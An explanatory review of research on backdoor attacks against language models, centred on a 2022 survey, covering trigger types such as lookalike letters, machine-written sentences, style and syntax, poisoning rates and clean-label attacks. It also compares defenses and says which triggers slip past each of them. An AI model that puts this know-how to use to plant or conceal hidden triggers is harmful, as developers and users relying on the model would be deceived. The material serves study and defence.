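# The 2022 review of backdoor attacks on language models by Minhui (Jason) Xue and colleagues

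## The review, its authors and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior that someone trains into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a character, a word, a sentence or some subtler feature of the text. Without it, the model works as its users expect. *Backdoors against natural language processing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2022) surveys the attacks that plant such backdoors and the defenses against them. Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including sorting texts into categories, translating them and answering questions about them.

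The survey appeared on pages 50 to 59 of the September 2022 issue of the magazine *IEEE Security and Privacy*. Shaofeng Li is the first of its six authors and Haojin Zhu the last. The other four are Tian Dong, Benjamin Zi Hao Zhao, Minhui Xue and Suguo Du. Xue, who also goes by Jason, was a lecturer at the University of Adelaide until 2022 and now leads an AI security team at Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO. In the abstract, Li and colleagues call data poisoning, and backdoor attacks specifically, a severe security threat in artificial intelligence, and they describe their paper as a comprehensive survey of the state of the art in NLP.

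This account is based on that abstract, later papers that cite the review and the authors' other work. Its writer did not read the full review, so cannot say how the six authors classified the attacks, which defenses they covered or what problems they left open.

Three of the review's six authors had co-written a more general survey of backdoors in 2020. Five of the six then built their own attacks. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in models for comment filtering, translation and question answering. After the review, four of the six turned to large language models. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) hid backdoors in adapters, the small sets of extra weights that people download to specialize such a model. Most of the definitions and formulas below come from this work.

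### A comment filter with a backdoor

A website might use a model to detect and block toxic comments. An attacker who wants to post abuse there picks a trigger, such as a made-up word, and adds it to a few hundred abusive comments. The attacker labels these comments harmless and slips them into the filter's training data. The site's developers then train the filter as usual. It blocks ordinary abuse and lets harmless comments through, but it also lets through the attacker's insults when they contain the made-up word. Li and colleagues attacked a toxic-comment filter this way in 2021, using triggers much less conspicuous than a made-up word.

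Victims often give attackers the access they need. Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, point out that people who lack data or computing power outsource their training or adopt data and models from third parties. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, a survey that cites the 2022 review, distinguish two methods of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. In model manipulation, the attacker changes the model's weights, loss function or training process.

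The wording of the review's abstract implies that backdoor attacks are a kind of data poisoning. That fits the comment filter, but it fits less well when an attacker edits a model's weights directly and then offers the model for download, since the victim's own data may be clean. The term "backdoor" is best used for the result, however the attacker produced it.

### The training objective

In their 2021 paper Li and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a quantity to minimize, given here in simpler notation:

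$$\min_{M} \; \big( L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{trigger}} \big)$$

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \sum_{(x,\,y) \in C} \ell\big(M(x),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{trigger}} = \sum_{x \in P} \ell\big(M(x \oplus \tau),\, t\big)$$

Here $M$ is the backdoored model. The first sum, $L_{\text{clean}}$, runs over the clean training set $C$, which pairs each text $x$ with its correct answer $y$. The second sum, $L_{\text{trigger}}$, runs over the texts $P$ that the attacker poisons. The trigger is $\tau$, and $\oplus$ is the operation that applies it to a text. The target output $t$ is the label or text that the attacker wants the model to produce when the trigger is present. For the comment filter, $t$ is "harmless".

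The loss function $\ell$ gives a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the listed one. For classifiers it is commonly the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the listed answer. The loss for an example is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

These losses explain why a backdoor forms. A filter that ignores the trigger does well on the first sum, but it adds about 4.6 to the second for each poisoned example that it is 99% sure is abusive, because the attacker has labeled that example harmless. A filter that passes every comment makes the second sum tiny but the first enormous. The filter with the lowest total loss judges comments normally and treats the trigger as an exception, so training pushes the model toward it.

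Together, the two sums are the usual training loss on a dataset that mixes clean and poisoned examples. An attacker who can only poison data therefore doesn't have to run the minimization, because the victim's developers do it when they train on data they believe to be sound. Li and colleagues assumed in 2021 that their attacker knew neither the model's architecture nor its weights, and controlled less than 3% of the training data. The share of training examples that the attacker has poisoned is called the injection rate.

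A year earlier, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, had defined a backdoor by its behavior, with no reference to training. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a benign model, $\mathcal{T}$ a function that turns ordinary inputs into triggered ones, and $R$ the malicious result. The backdoored model $\mathcal{G}$ then satisfies

$$\mathcal{G}(x) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{F}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ carries no trigger} \\ R & \text{if } x \text{ carries the trigger} \end{cases}$$

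This ideal requires that the two models agree on every untriggered input and that the trigger always works. Real training only gets close to it, and in their later formulation Dong and colleagues require only that the compromised model behave *approximately* like the clean one on clean data.

### Measuring a backdoor, and missing one

Since a real backdoor falls short of the ideal in two respects, researchers measure it with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that yield the target output:

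$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(M(x'_i) = t\right)$$

where $x'_i$ is a triggered input, $N$ is the number of attempts, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the attempt works and 0 when it does not. If an attacker posts 1,000 abusive comments with the trigger and the filter passes 970, the rate is 97%.

The choice of those 1,000 comments matters because a filter without a backdoor would also pass harmless comments containing a trigger, and counting them would inflate the success rate. Cheng and colleagues describe a stricter measure for classifiers, the label flip rate, which counts only inputs that did not originally belong to the target class. They also caution that noisy data or a shift in a text's meaning can distort the success rate. For example, an insult may no longer be insulting after half of it is rewritten, in which case the filter is right to let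 it through.

The second number is clean performance, which is how well the backdoored model does on inputs without the trigger. The measure depends on the task. For the comment filter, Li and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier separates two groups. Random guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%.

Clean performance is also what developers check before they deploy a model, so they miss the backdoor. The first sum in the training objective rewards the model for doing well on clean examples, so a test on clean examples measures what the attacker set out to preserve. In the 2021 paper, the untouched filter scored 94.80%. Fifteen backdoored filters, with triggers of different lengths and positions, scored between 94.21% and 95.32%. Ten of them beat the untouched filter, so nobody could identify the backdoored ones from these scores.

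A larger test set would hardly help. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one comment in a million. The validation set in the 2021 paper held 3,245 comments, so the chance that it would contain the trigger is about 0.3%. Even if it did, a single wrong answer would look like one of the filter's ordinary mistakes. The tester would have to guess the trigger to detect the backdoor with this kind of test.

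### Ordinary poisoning and adversarial examples

Two other kinds of attack resemble backdoors closely enough to cause confusion.

Ordinary data poisoning also corrupts the training set, but it makes the model worse in general. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks against Learning-Based Algorithms*, a book that two of the review's authors co-wrote, explain the difference using the decision boundary, the line between inputs to which a classifier gives different labels. Ordinary poisoning disturbs this boundary and leaves the trained model flawed. A backdoor barely moves the boundary but creates what they call a "shortcut". When the trigger appears, the model ignores the rest of the input's features and responds only to the trigger. A developer has some chance of noticing ordinary poisoning because performance on clean inputs drops. The 2021 paper treats the preservation of normal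 function as the key difference between the two attacks.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker alters an input to a trained model, usually slightly, until the model gets it wrong, without interfering with the model's training. The attacker has to find a weakness the model already has. With text, that means searching for the words that determine the model's decision, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose almost any word and make the model respond to it, as Li and colleagues remark. The same trigger then works on many inputs.

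In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and testing data. The attacker has to teach the model the trigger and later present it. Presenting it to the comment filter is easy, since anyone can post a comment. In other cases, the victim may supply the trigger. Dong and colleagues consider triggers that victims would type of their own accord, such as a request to a medical chatbot to suggest effective drugs. An attacker who guesses such a phrase correctly needs no access to the input.

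### Why text is harder to alter than pictures

Much of the early research on backdoors dealt with images, and the methods do not carry over easily to text. An image is a grid of numbers, and no viewer will notice if a pixel's brightness goes from 200 to 201 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker can spread thousands of such changes over a picture. One of the image attacks that Li and colleagues surveyed in 2020 hides a message in the least significant bits of the pixels, the digits that affect the picture least.

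Text is discrete, so it can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. Changing one letter of "kind" can produce a different word, "king". The words in a sentence also depend on one another, so an insertion can ruin the grammar or the meaning. In their 2021 paper, Li and colleagues criticize earlier attacks on NLP systems for using misspellings and ungrammatical sentences as triggers, which human inspectors could easily recognize and remove. A good text trigger has to keep the passage readable and fit its context, but the model must still be able to detect it.

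It is unclear how much human readers matter. The same paper notes that large models need more training data than people can process, so a misspelling in that data may go unnoticed. Readers matter more for small, hand-checked datasets. They also matter once the model is in use, when a moderator or customer may see the triggered text.

### The survey of 2020

*Deep Learning Backdoors* was the group's earlier overview. Li, Shiqing Ma, Xue and Zhao wrote the chapter, posted it in July 2020 and revised it in February 2021. It covers what attackers need to know and control, ways to make triggers inconspicuous, detection and defense, and a benign use of backdoors as watermarks that let owners prove a model is theirs.

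Nearly all of this concerns images. The chapter opens with a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign because someone has stuck a yellow square on it. The formula for applying a trigger is also written for images, with a mask that selects some pixels and a pattern that replaces them. Language has one paragraph in a short survey of other applications, which also covers object detection, graphs, reinforcement learning and federated learning (training that many participants share without pooling their data).

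That paragraph lists five attacks. Liu and colleagues attacked a model that recognizes the attitude of a sentence, using a crafted sequence of words at a fixed position as the trigger. Dai and colleagues put whole trigger sentences into the training data of a sentiment classifier. Chen and colleagues extended triggers from sentences to words and single characters, and Lin and colleagues combined two sentences with very different meanings. Kurita and colleagues attacked pretrained language models, which developers train on general text and then adapt to particular tasks. They replaced the trigger's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, with one they had made.

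Li and colleagues also object that most of this work had looked only at text classification, such as judging whether a film review is favorable or a post is hateful. A classifier has only a few possible answers, and the attacker just needs to change one to another. Translation and question answering, which require the model to produce or pick out a piece of text, were still largely unexplored, and the group's own 2021 attacks targeted both.

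## How triggers are made and where the poison enters

In *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, Sheng and colleagues sort text triggers by whether the attacker changes characters, words or sentences. In the 2020 chapter, Li and colleagues sort attackers by how much of the data, the model and the training process they can access. Neither scheme comes from the 2022 review.

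### Characters, words and sentences

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Character triggers interfere with this step. Chen and colleagues, for example, inserted control characters, which computers process but usually don't display. When the tokenizer can't match a word to its vocabulary, it substitutes a marker for unknown text, and the model can learn to treat that marker as a trigger. Readers may not notice the control characters, but a program that checks every character will find them.

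Kurita and colleagues inserted rare strings such as "cf" as word triggers. Their rarity keeps ordinary users from setting off the backdoor by accident, but it makes the trigger look out of place. Other attackers replace words with synonyms, or use several common words that work only in combination. Of the 22 attacks that Sheng and colleagues tabulate, 13 use only words and two use characters.

Dai and colleagues used a sentence as the trigger and inserted the same one at random places. In a film review, a sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" looks less odd than "cf", but it can still interrupt the text around it, and someone who reads through the dataset may notice the repetition.

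Software can look for such oddities by calculating perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of $m$ words with probability $P$,

$$\text{PPL} = P(w_1, \ldots, w_m)^{-1/m}$$

If the model gives each of ten words a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. If an attacker adds "cf" with a probability of one in a million and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 123.

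### Syntax and style

Qi and colleagues made triggers without inserting anything. In one attack they paraphrased texts to fit a sentence structure that was rare in the training data, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. In another they rewrote texts in a distinctive style, such as the Bible's. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Fendley, Staley and colleagues call such features "meta-triggers", as opposed to "concrete" triggers, which an attacker applies with a fixed edit.

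A search for strange words finds nothing in these rewritten texts, but the easier a style is for a model to learn, the more likely people are to notice it. Qi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell rewritten texts from originals and chose the style that the classifiers recognized best. Paraphrasing can also destroy the meaning. In one example, a program that imposed a rare syntax turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there."

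That example comes from You and Lowd (2025), who tested several triggers on human readers in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*. They poisoned 5% of the training data of a film-review classifier, then asked seven native English speakers to pick out the poisoned texts from a set that was half clean. The readers also judged whether each text was favorable or unfavorable, which showed whether its label was right.

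| Trigger | Attack success rate | Poisoned texts that readers missed | Texts that matched their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7% | 22.1% | 69.2% |
| Rare syntax | 80.6% | 37.9% | 17.7% |
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 36.4% | 86.7% |
| Style of a tweet | 95.9% | 54.3% | 100% |
| Informal language and slang only | 97.3% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Paraphrase in no set style | 10.9% | 93.6% | 100% |

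The plain paraphrase got past nearly all the readers, but the classifier hardly learned it. You and Lowd's own method uses one feature of a style, such as slang, and leaves out giveaways like hashtags. In this test, that made it harder to spot without making it less successful. The test was small, with 20 poisoned texts per attack. The readers also knew they were looking for poison, so someone skimming a dataset would probably miss more.

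The results also cast doubt on automatic measures of stealth. The inserted sentence scored highest on one of these measures, but the readers caught it most often.

### Data, models and code

An attacker who can only poison data has to get the poisoned text into someone else's training set. Li and colleagues suggest Wikipedia as a possible route, since developers often train language models on it. The 2020 chapter classifies access to a small part of the training data as a grey-box setting. Its example is a face-recognition system that Chen and colleagues backdoored with five poisoned images in a training set of 600,000.

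Someone who supplies a pretrained language model can do more. Kurita and colleagues planted their backdoor in such a model. Shen and colleagues went further by training the model to produce a fixed list of numbers, not tied to any label, whenever the trigger appeared, and to match a clean copy of itself otherwise. Any classifier the victim later builds on the model receives those numbers when the trigger appears, so the attacker needs to know little about the classifier's task. Sheng and colleagues conclude that model manipulation helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning, in which the victim trains the model further on a smaller, task-specific dataset. However, the attacker must control the original training.

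Li and colleagues also call this setting grey-box if the attacker has the model but not its training data. They use "white-box" only for an attacker with full access to both.

A third way to insert a backdoor is through training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker could hide an extra loss function in a public code library. When developers train with that library, the code generates poisoned examples and trains the backdoor into the model, even if the developers' data and starting model are clean. The chapter calls this black-box because the attacker never touches the data or the training process directly. It gives the same label to malware that overwrites a model's weights in memory. That label is a stretch because the malware's author needs to know the model's architecture, though the chapter notes that a snapshot of the victim's system can reveal it.

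Other researchers use these labels differently. In their 2021 paper, Li and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who backdoors a model and posts it online. They call an attacker who can only poison data "grey-box", but Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call the same attacker "black-box" in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. Readers comparing papers should therefore go by what the attacker controls, not by the label.

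### Lookalike letters

The Latin letter "e" and a letter in the Cyrillic alphabet look the same on a screen, but computers store them under different numbers. Li and colleagues based the first of their two 2021 attacks on such lookalikes, called homographs. They replaced a few characters of a toxic comment with homographs and labeled the comment harmless. The comment looked the same to a reader, but the tokenizer replaced the altered word with its marker for unknown text, and the toxicity filter learned to link that marker with the answer "harmless".

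With 3% of the training data poisoned, a single lookalike at the start of a comment worked 83.70% of the time. Two worked 94.95% of the time and four 99.45%, and a fifth added nothing. With three lookalikes per comment, poisoning only 87 comments, or 0.3% of the training set, gave a success rate of 97.91%.

The trigger may be less secret than its disguise suggests, because the filter responds to the unknown-text marker, which other characters missing from the vocabulary can also produce. A user who starts a comment with an unusual symbol might set off the backdoor by accident.

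Li and colleagues also attacked a system that translates English into French. When the trigger appeared, the system put a false sentence about election information before the correct translation. They trained the model with lookalikes at the start of the sentence. Three lookalikes worked 99.8% of the time at the start of a sentence, but only 5.7% of the time at the end.

Xue and colleagues concede that a simple word-error checker, such as a spell checker, can filter out the lookalikes before training. They add that this takes time and may delete legitimate uses, such as those in mathematical formulas. Still, the attack mainly threatens developers who don't clean their data, since routine cleaning can stop it.

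### Machine-written sentences

Li and colleagues designed the second attack to get past such checkers. They had a language model continue each text they wanted to poison, and the continuation served as the trigger. The same model wrote every continuation, but each one was different, so an inspector had no repeated sentence to find.

They used two generators. One was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, which they trained on text similar to the victim's. The other steered GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, toward a chosen topic. To check that the filter wasn't just learning topics, they trained it on continuations about subjects such as law and science and tested it on others about the military and monsters. The attack still worked 97% of the time with 3% of the data poisoned. Some of the continuations contained insults, and the filter still let them through.

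It is unclear what the filter had learned to recognize. The researchers compared the length, wording, repetition and perplexity of the generated sentences with those of human ones, and left style and other features to later research. Their results suggest that clumsy writing makes a better trigger. On toxic comments, the LSTM had its highest success rate, 99.40% at 1% poisoning, when it used its crudest way of choosing words. The researchers acknowledge that this also made its sentences repetitive and sometimes meaningless. GPT-2's sentences were more natural, but it generated them so slowly that the researchers could poison less than 0.5% of the translation data.

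Their evidence that the sentences would fool people is weaker. They measured fluency by perplexity, and the sentences from GPT-2 scored best. But they also used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity, and a model tends to assign high probability to text like its own.

### How much poison an attack needs

Both of the paper's attacks reached a success rate of at least 97% on toxic comments with 3% of the data poisoned. In translation, the generated sentences reached 95.1% with less than 0.5% poisoned. In question answering, lookalikes reached 91.12% after a model previously trained on 92,024 examples was trained on 27 poisoned ones, equal to about 0.029% of the earlier total. The question-answering attack requires more from the attacker than that share suggests, because the false answer must also be in the passage that the model searches.

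A small percentage can also be misleading when the dataset is large. The translation dataset held about 40.8 million sentence pairs, so "less than 0.5%" meant up to 200,000 poisoned pairs, more than most attackers could insert into someone else's data.

Later work indicates that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

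More people could therefore attempt such an attack, since one person can write 250 web pages but nobody can write 3% of the text that a large model trains on. The pages would still have to reach the training set, and the backdoor would have to last. A similar backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text.

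### Poison with correct labels

Most of the attacks described so far mislabel their poisoned examples, and a person who reads an insult labeled "harmless" will suspect tampering. In a clean-label attack, the altered examples keep their correct labels. To attack the comment filter this way, someone would add the trigger only to harmless comments in the training data, then add it to insults once the filter is in use.

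This is difficult because a friendly comment already gives the filter good reason to answer "harmless". The training loss is therefore small whether or not the filter uses the trigger, so training does little to strengthen the link between the trigger and that answer. In the 2020 chapter, Li and colleagues report that one clean-label attack on images had to alter more than 30% of the pictures in the target class. Turner and colleagues got around this by making the altered pictures harder to recognize, so that the model had to rely on the trigger.

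Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, apply a similar idea to text. They put the trigger into examples that are hard for a stand-in model to classify. With 2% of the data poisoned, this raised the average success rate from 42% to 68% over 48 combinations of attack, dataset and model. The gains varied widely. Against a hate-speech classifier built on the language model BERT, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% when the trigger was an inserted sentence, but only from 0% to 21% when it was a biblical style. They assume an attacker who can read the whole training set, which someone posting text on the web usually can't do.

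Some attacks that researchers test as clean-label actually use mislabeled texts. In You and Lowd's test, only 17.7% of the texts with a rare syntax matched their label, because paraphrasing had changed or destroyed the meaning of the others. The wrong labels probably helped the attack succeed. You and Lowd's slang trigger had a 97.3% success rate without that help, so clean-label attacks on text can now be effective with correct labels, at least on a small dataset. The attacker had to poison about 350 of the 6,920 short texts, or 5%.

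Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, strengthened both clean-label and mislabeled attacks by adding a loss term that concentrates the model's attention on the trigger. Adding this term requires control of the training, and an attacker with that control rarely needs to worry about labels. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) points out that research on clean-label poisoning has dealt mainly with classifiers. In a chatbot's training data, the "label" is a whole response, so a correct one is harder to define.

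### Triggers for current models

Attackers can make a generative model do more than output a wrong label. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant its opinions or write exploitable code. Triggers have changed less than these goals, and Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) find in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* that most attacks on large language models still use fixed words or sentences.

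One reason may be that subtle triggers are harder to teach. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on poisoned data in the usual way, five of their six styles worked at most 11% of the time. They needed a modified loss function to make style triggers reliable, and an attacker who can only poison data cannot change the loss. The 250-document result also concerns a fixed phrase, so it does not show that so few documents could teach a large model to respond to a style.

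Still, researchers are moving toward triggers that occur in normal use. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes one based on the emotional tone of a request, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers that combine ordinary technical terms. Das and colleagues study triggers that are topics, such as a politician or a company. They call these "semantic" and call triggers that are specific words "syntactic". Their syntactic triggers are different from the sentence structures that Qi and colleagues used. In more than 1,000 evaluations, both kinds could make a model more negative about a topic, and topic triggers were generally more effective. Making the model more favorable was difficult with either kind.

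Das and colleagues assume that the attacker is the company or person who built the model. A topic, such as a politician, is the most useful trigger for this attacker, because anyone who asks about the topic activates the backdoor and the question contains no strange word for a filter to catch.

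## How defenses work and where they fail

In the 2020 chapter, Li and colleagues divide a defender's work into three tasks: checking whether a model has a backdoor, identifying the trigger, and removing the behavior. Not every method does all three. For example, a website can block suspicious comments without repairing its filter, and a company can discard a suspect model without learning the trigger.

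The chapter also distinguishes checks made before deployment from those made after. Before deployment, defenders have time to examine or alter the model, but they have no example of the trigger. Once the model is in use, they can inspect each text it receives, including any that contains the trigger.

### Deleting words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, describe a check for models in use. It relies on the fact that an out-of-place word raises a text's perplexity. A separate language model, GPT-2, computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text and then the perplexity $p_i$ of the text without its $i$-th word. The suspicion score of that word is

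$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the classifier. In the earlier example of ten ordinary words plus "cf", deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity from about 123 to 50, so "cf" scores about 73. The defender needs only some clean examples to set the threshold, not the training data or the classifier's weights.

One film review in the tests contained the words "leave frowns on mn more than a few faces". ONION deleted the trigger, "mn", but also the harmless word "screen" from earlier in the sentence. It wrongly removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, but the classifier's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

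ONION stops some attacks much better than others. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* lists its results on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with BERT as the classifier. ONION cut the success rate of BadNet from 100% to 38.05%, but it cut the success rate of Dai and colleagues' attack, which inserts a whole sentence, only from 100% to 75.6%. Gu and colleagues invented BadNet for images, and the ONION tests used a text version that inserts a rare word.

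The 38.05% attack success rate comes mostly from triggers that ONION missed. ONION left the rare trigger word in 222 of the 912 poisoned reviews, and the attack worked on all of them. It deleted the word from the other 690, and the attack then worked on only 18.12% of those. Some of these successes are probably ordinary errors, since the classifier also misclassified about 9% of clean reviews.

An inserted sentence is harder to remove because its words fit together. *RAP* (2021) points out that a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity of the text around it. Deleting "watched" from "I watched this 3D movie" makes the text less fluent, so the defense gives the word a low score and keeps it.

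This explanation doesn't cover every result. With ONION in use on AG News, a set of news texts, the rare-word attack succeeded 52.29% of the time and the sentence attack only 36.61%. This is probably because Qi and colleagues inserted five rare words into each news text but only one into each film review, so ONION had more triggers to find.

Triggers that don't depend on particular words are even harder to defend against. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, the attack based on emotional tone still worked at least 98% of the time on AG News after ONION had cleaned the inputs to several large language models.

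### Changing the text and watching the answer

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for images and later extended it to text. STRIP makes several copies of an input, changes each one at random and runs them through the model. Copies of a clean film review should get varied answers, since replacing "superb" with "dull" may turn a favorable review into an unfavorable one. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) explains that the answers should vary less if the review contains a trigger, because the trigger determines them.

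STRIP measures this with entropy. If the model gives label $k$ the probability $q_k$, the entropy of its answer is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

With two labels, the entropy is 1 when the model assigns them equal probability and about 0.08 when it assigns 99% to one. Low entropy across the copies suggests a trigger.

STRIP can fail because its random changes may destroy the trigger. If it replaces 40% of the words, a one-word trigger survives in 60% of the copies, but a five-word trigger sentence survives intact in only about 8%. Replacing fewer words protects the trigger, but it also makes the answers to clean texts vary less, so clean texts are harder to tell from poisoned ones.

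RAP avoids this by adding a word instead of replacing any. The defender prepares a rare word that sharply lowers the model's confidence when inserted into clean texts. If a text contains a trigger, the confidence barely changes, so the defender flags the text as poisoned. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), which describes the procedure, used "cf" as the defender's word, a string that attackers also often use. Preparing the word requires access to the model and some clean data. In sentiment tests, *RAP* reports that the method let through fewer poisoned texts than STRIP or ONION when all three wrongly rejected the same share of clean ones.

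### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a model may want to check it for a backdoor before using it, without having any suspicious text to examine. For image models, Wang and colleagues developed Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest change that makes a model give a particular label to almost any input. An unusually small change may be a trigger. Li and colleagues object that such a change may instead be an ordinary feature that strongly indicates the label, such as a deer's antlers. The same problem arises with text classifiers, since adding "superb" makes many reviews look favorable to a model that has no backdoor.

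Searching for a trigger is also harder in text than in images, because software can adjust pixels gradually but not words. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 900 million two-word triggers.

T-Miner, by Azizi and colleagues, trains a second model to rewrite texts so that the classifier changes its answer. It collects the words the model adds and keeps those that change the answer on many different texts. It then feeds these words to the classifier and checks whether their last-layer representations stand apart from those of random text. If they do, T-Miner reports a backdoor. Cheng and colleagues list it as effective only against word triggers and note that it has difficulty generating complex ones.

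Piccolo, by Liu and colleagues, converts the classifier into an equivalent form that accepts mixtures of words, so that it can search for triggers gradually. It starts with a blend of many words, shifts the weights toward those that push the classifier to the suspected target label, and ends with a short list of likely trigger words. It then tests whether these words control the classifier's answer. Cheng and colleagues report that Piccolo also works for triggers based on inserted sentences and unusual syntax, but not for those based on style. Piccolo needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send texts to a company's model can't use it.

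### Pruning and retraining

Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without looking for it first. One method is fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues introduced for images. The defender runs clean inputs through the model and deletes the neurons that stay inactive, because these may be the ones that respond to the trigger. The defender then fine-tunes what is left on clean data.

Li and colleagues explain that pruning alone may not work because the same neuron can serve both normal and malicious behavior. Deleting such a neuron makes the model less accurate, while keeping it preserves the backdoor. Fine-tuning alone may also fail, because some attackers design their backdoors to survive it. They also warn that pruning can alter properties that an accuracy test doesn't measure, such as bias.

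Zhang and colleagues tried resetting the upper layers of a pretrained language model to random values before fine-tuning. This works if the attacker's changes are mostly in those layers, but other attackers have put them in lower layers.

A defender who has the training data can clean it and train again. CUBE, by Cui and colleagues, first trains a model on the suspect data and groups the examples by how that model represents them internally. It keeps only the largest groups, assuming that the poisoned examples are few and lie apart from the rest. Cleaning the data doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model without it.

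### The 2021 countermeasure

In their 2021 paper, Li and colleagues argue that detection methods for images can't be applied directly to text, because both the data and the structure of the models differ. The warning was fair, but researchers have adapted the ideas behind several image defenses to text, including STRIP, trigger reconstruction and fine-pruning.

The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure. The defender takes about 1,000 random samples, adds poisoned ones and measures how often the model gives an unexpected output. If the rate exceeds a threshold of 90% or 95%, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor. The description is slightly unclear because it says only a small proportion of the samples are poisoned. Such a high threshold makes sense only if the defender calculates the rate over the poisoned samples alone.

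A more serious problem is that the defender can't make the right poisoned samples without knowing whether the attacker used lookalike letters or machine-written sentences. Even knowing the type may not be enough, because in the paper's translation experiment, lookalikes that nearly always worked at the start of a sentence rarely worked at the end. A defender who tried them at the end would wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

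The thresholds are also high enough that the researchers' own question-answering backdoor, which worked about 91% of the time, would exceed only the lower one. The countermeasure is best seen as a way to confirm a specific suspicion.

### Which triggers get through

Cheng and colleagues compare 35 defenses, using "cf" as the trigger and poisoning 10% of the training data. They also record which other kinds of trigger each defense can handle. The table shows six of the defenses.

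| Defense | Attack success rate with "cf" | Accuracy on clean texts | Other triggers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.20% | All |
| ONION | 63.66% | 91.06% | Sentence, style, syntax |
| STRIP | 28.62% | 91.39% | Style, syntax |
| RAP | 27.19% | 91.71% | Style, syntax |
| Translating the text and back | 78.63% | 81.23% | Style untested |
| Fine-pruning | 10.60% | 92.00% | Sentence; style and syntax untested |
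| CUBE | 26.98% | 90.76% | None of these |

Of the 35 defenses, only seven detect style triggers and 15 detect syntactic ones. Four of the others were not tested on style triggers, and one was not tested on syntactic triggers. The seven that detect style triggers are of limited use to someone with a finished model, because four clean the training data, two retrain the model, and only one screens incoming texts.

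Rewriting every incoming text can disrupt a syntactic trigger, but it also damages clean texts. When Qi and colleagues tried this against their own syntactic attack on film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 98.18% to 61.97%, according to Sheng and colleagues. The classifier's accuracy on clean reviews fell by 11.65 percentage points. Few companies would accept that loss for a defense that still fails more often than not.

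Most of these methods were also built for classifiers. Cheng and colleagues find that defenders have paid little attention to models that generate text, which have no short list of labels to check for suspicious bias.

### How researchers test defenses

Published attack success rates depend heavily on the test. A rare-word attack still succeeded against ONION 38.05% of the time in experiments by ONION's creators, but 63.66% of the time in Cheng and colleagues' comparison. ONION's threshold may explain part of the gap, since Qi and colleagues found that lowering it stopped more attacks.

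Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading security and AI conferences. About 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny, easily classified images. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defense takes to run. Most tests used old attacks with visible triggers and wrong labels, and few covered clean-label attacks.

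About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and designs the attack to get around it. Defense methods are public, so attackers can study them. In *Trigger Where It Hurts*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2025) score each possible trigger by its expected success minus its risk of detection. They report a 97.8% success rate and resistance to several defenses. A test with the trigger "cf" is weak evidence of how a defense would do against such an attacker.

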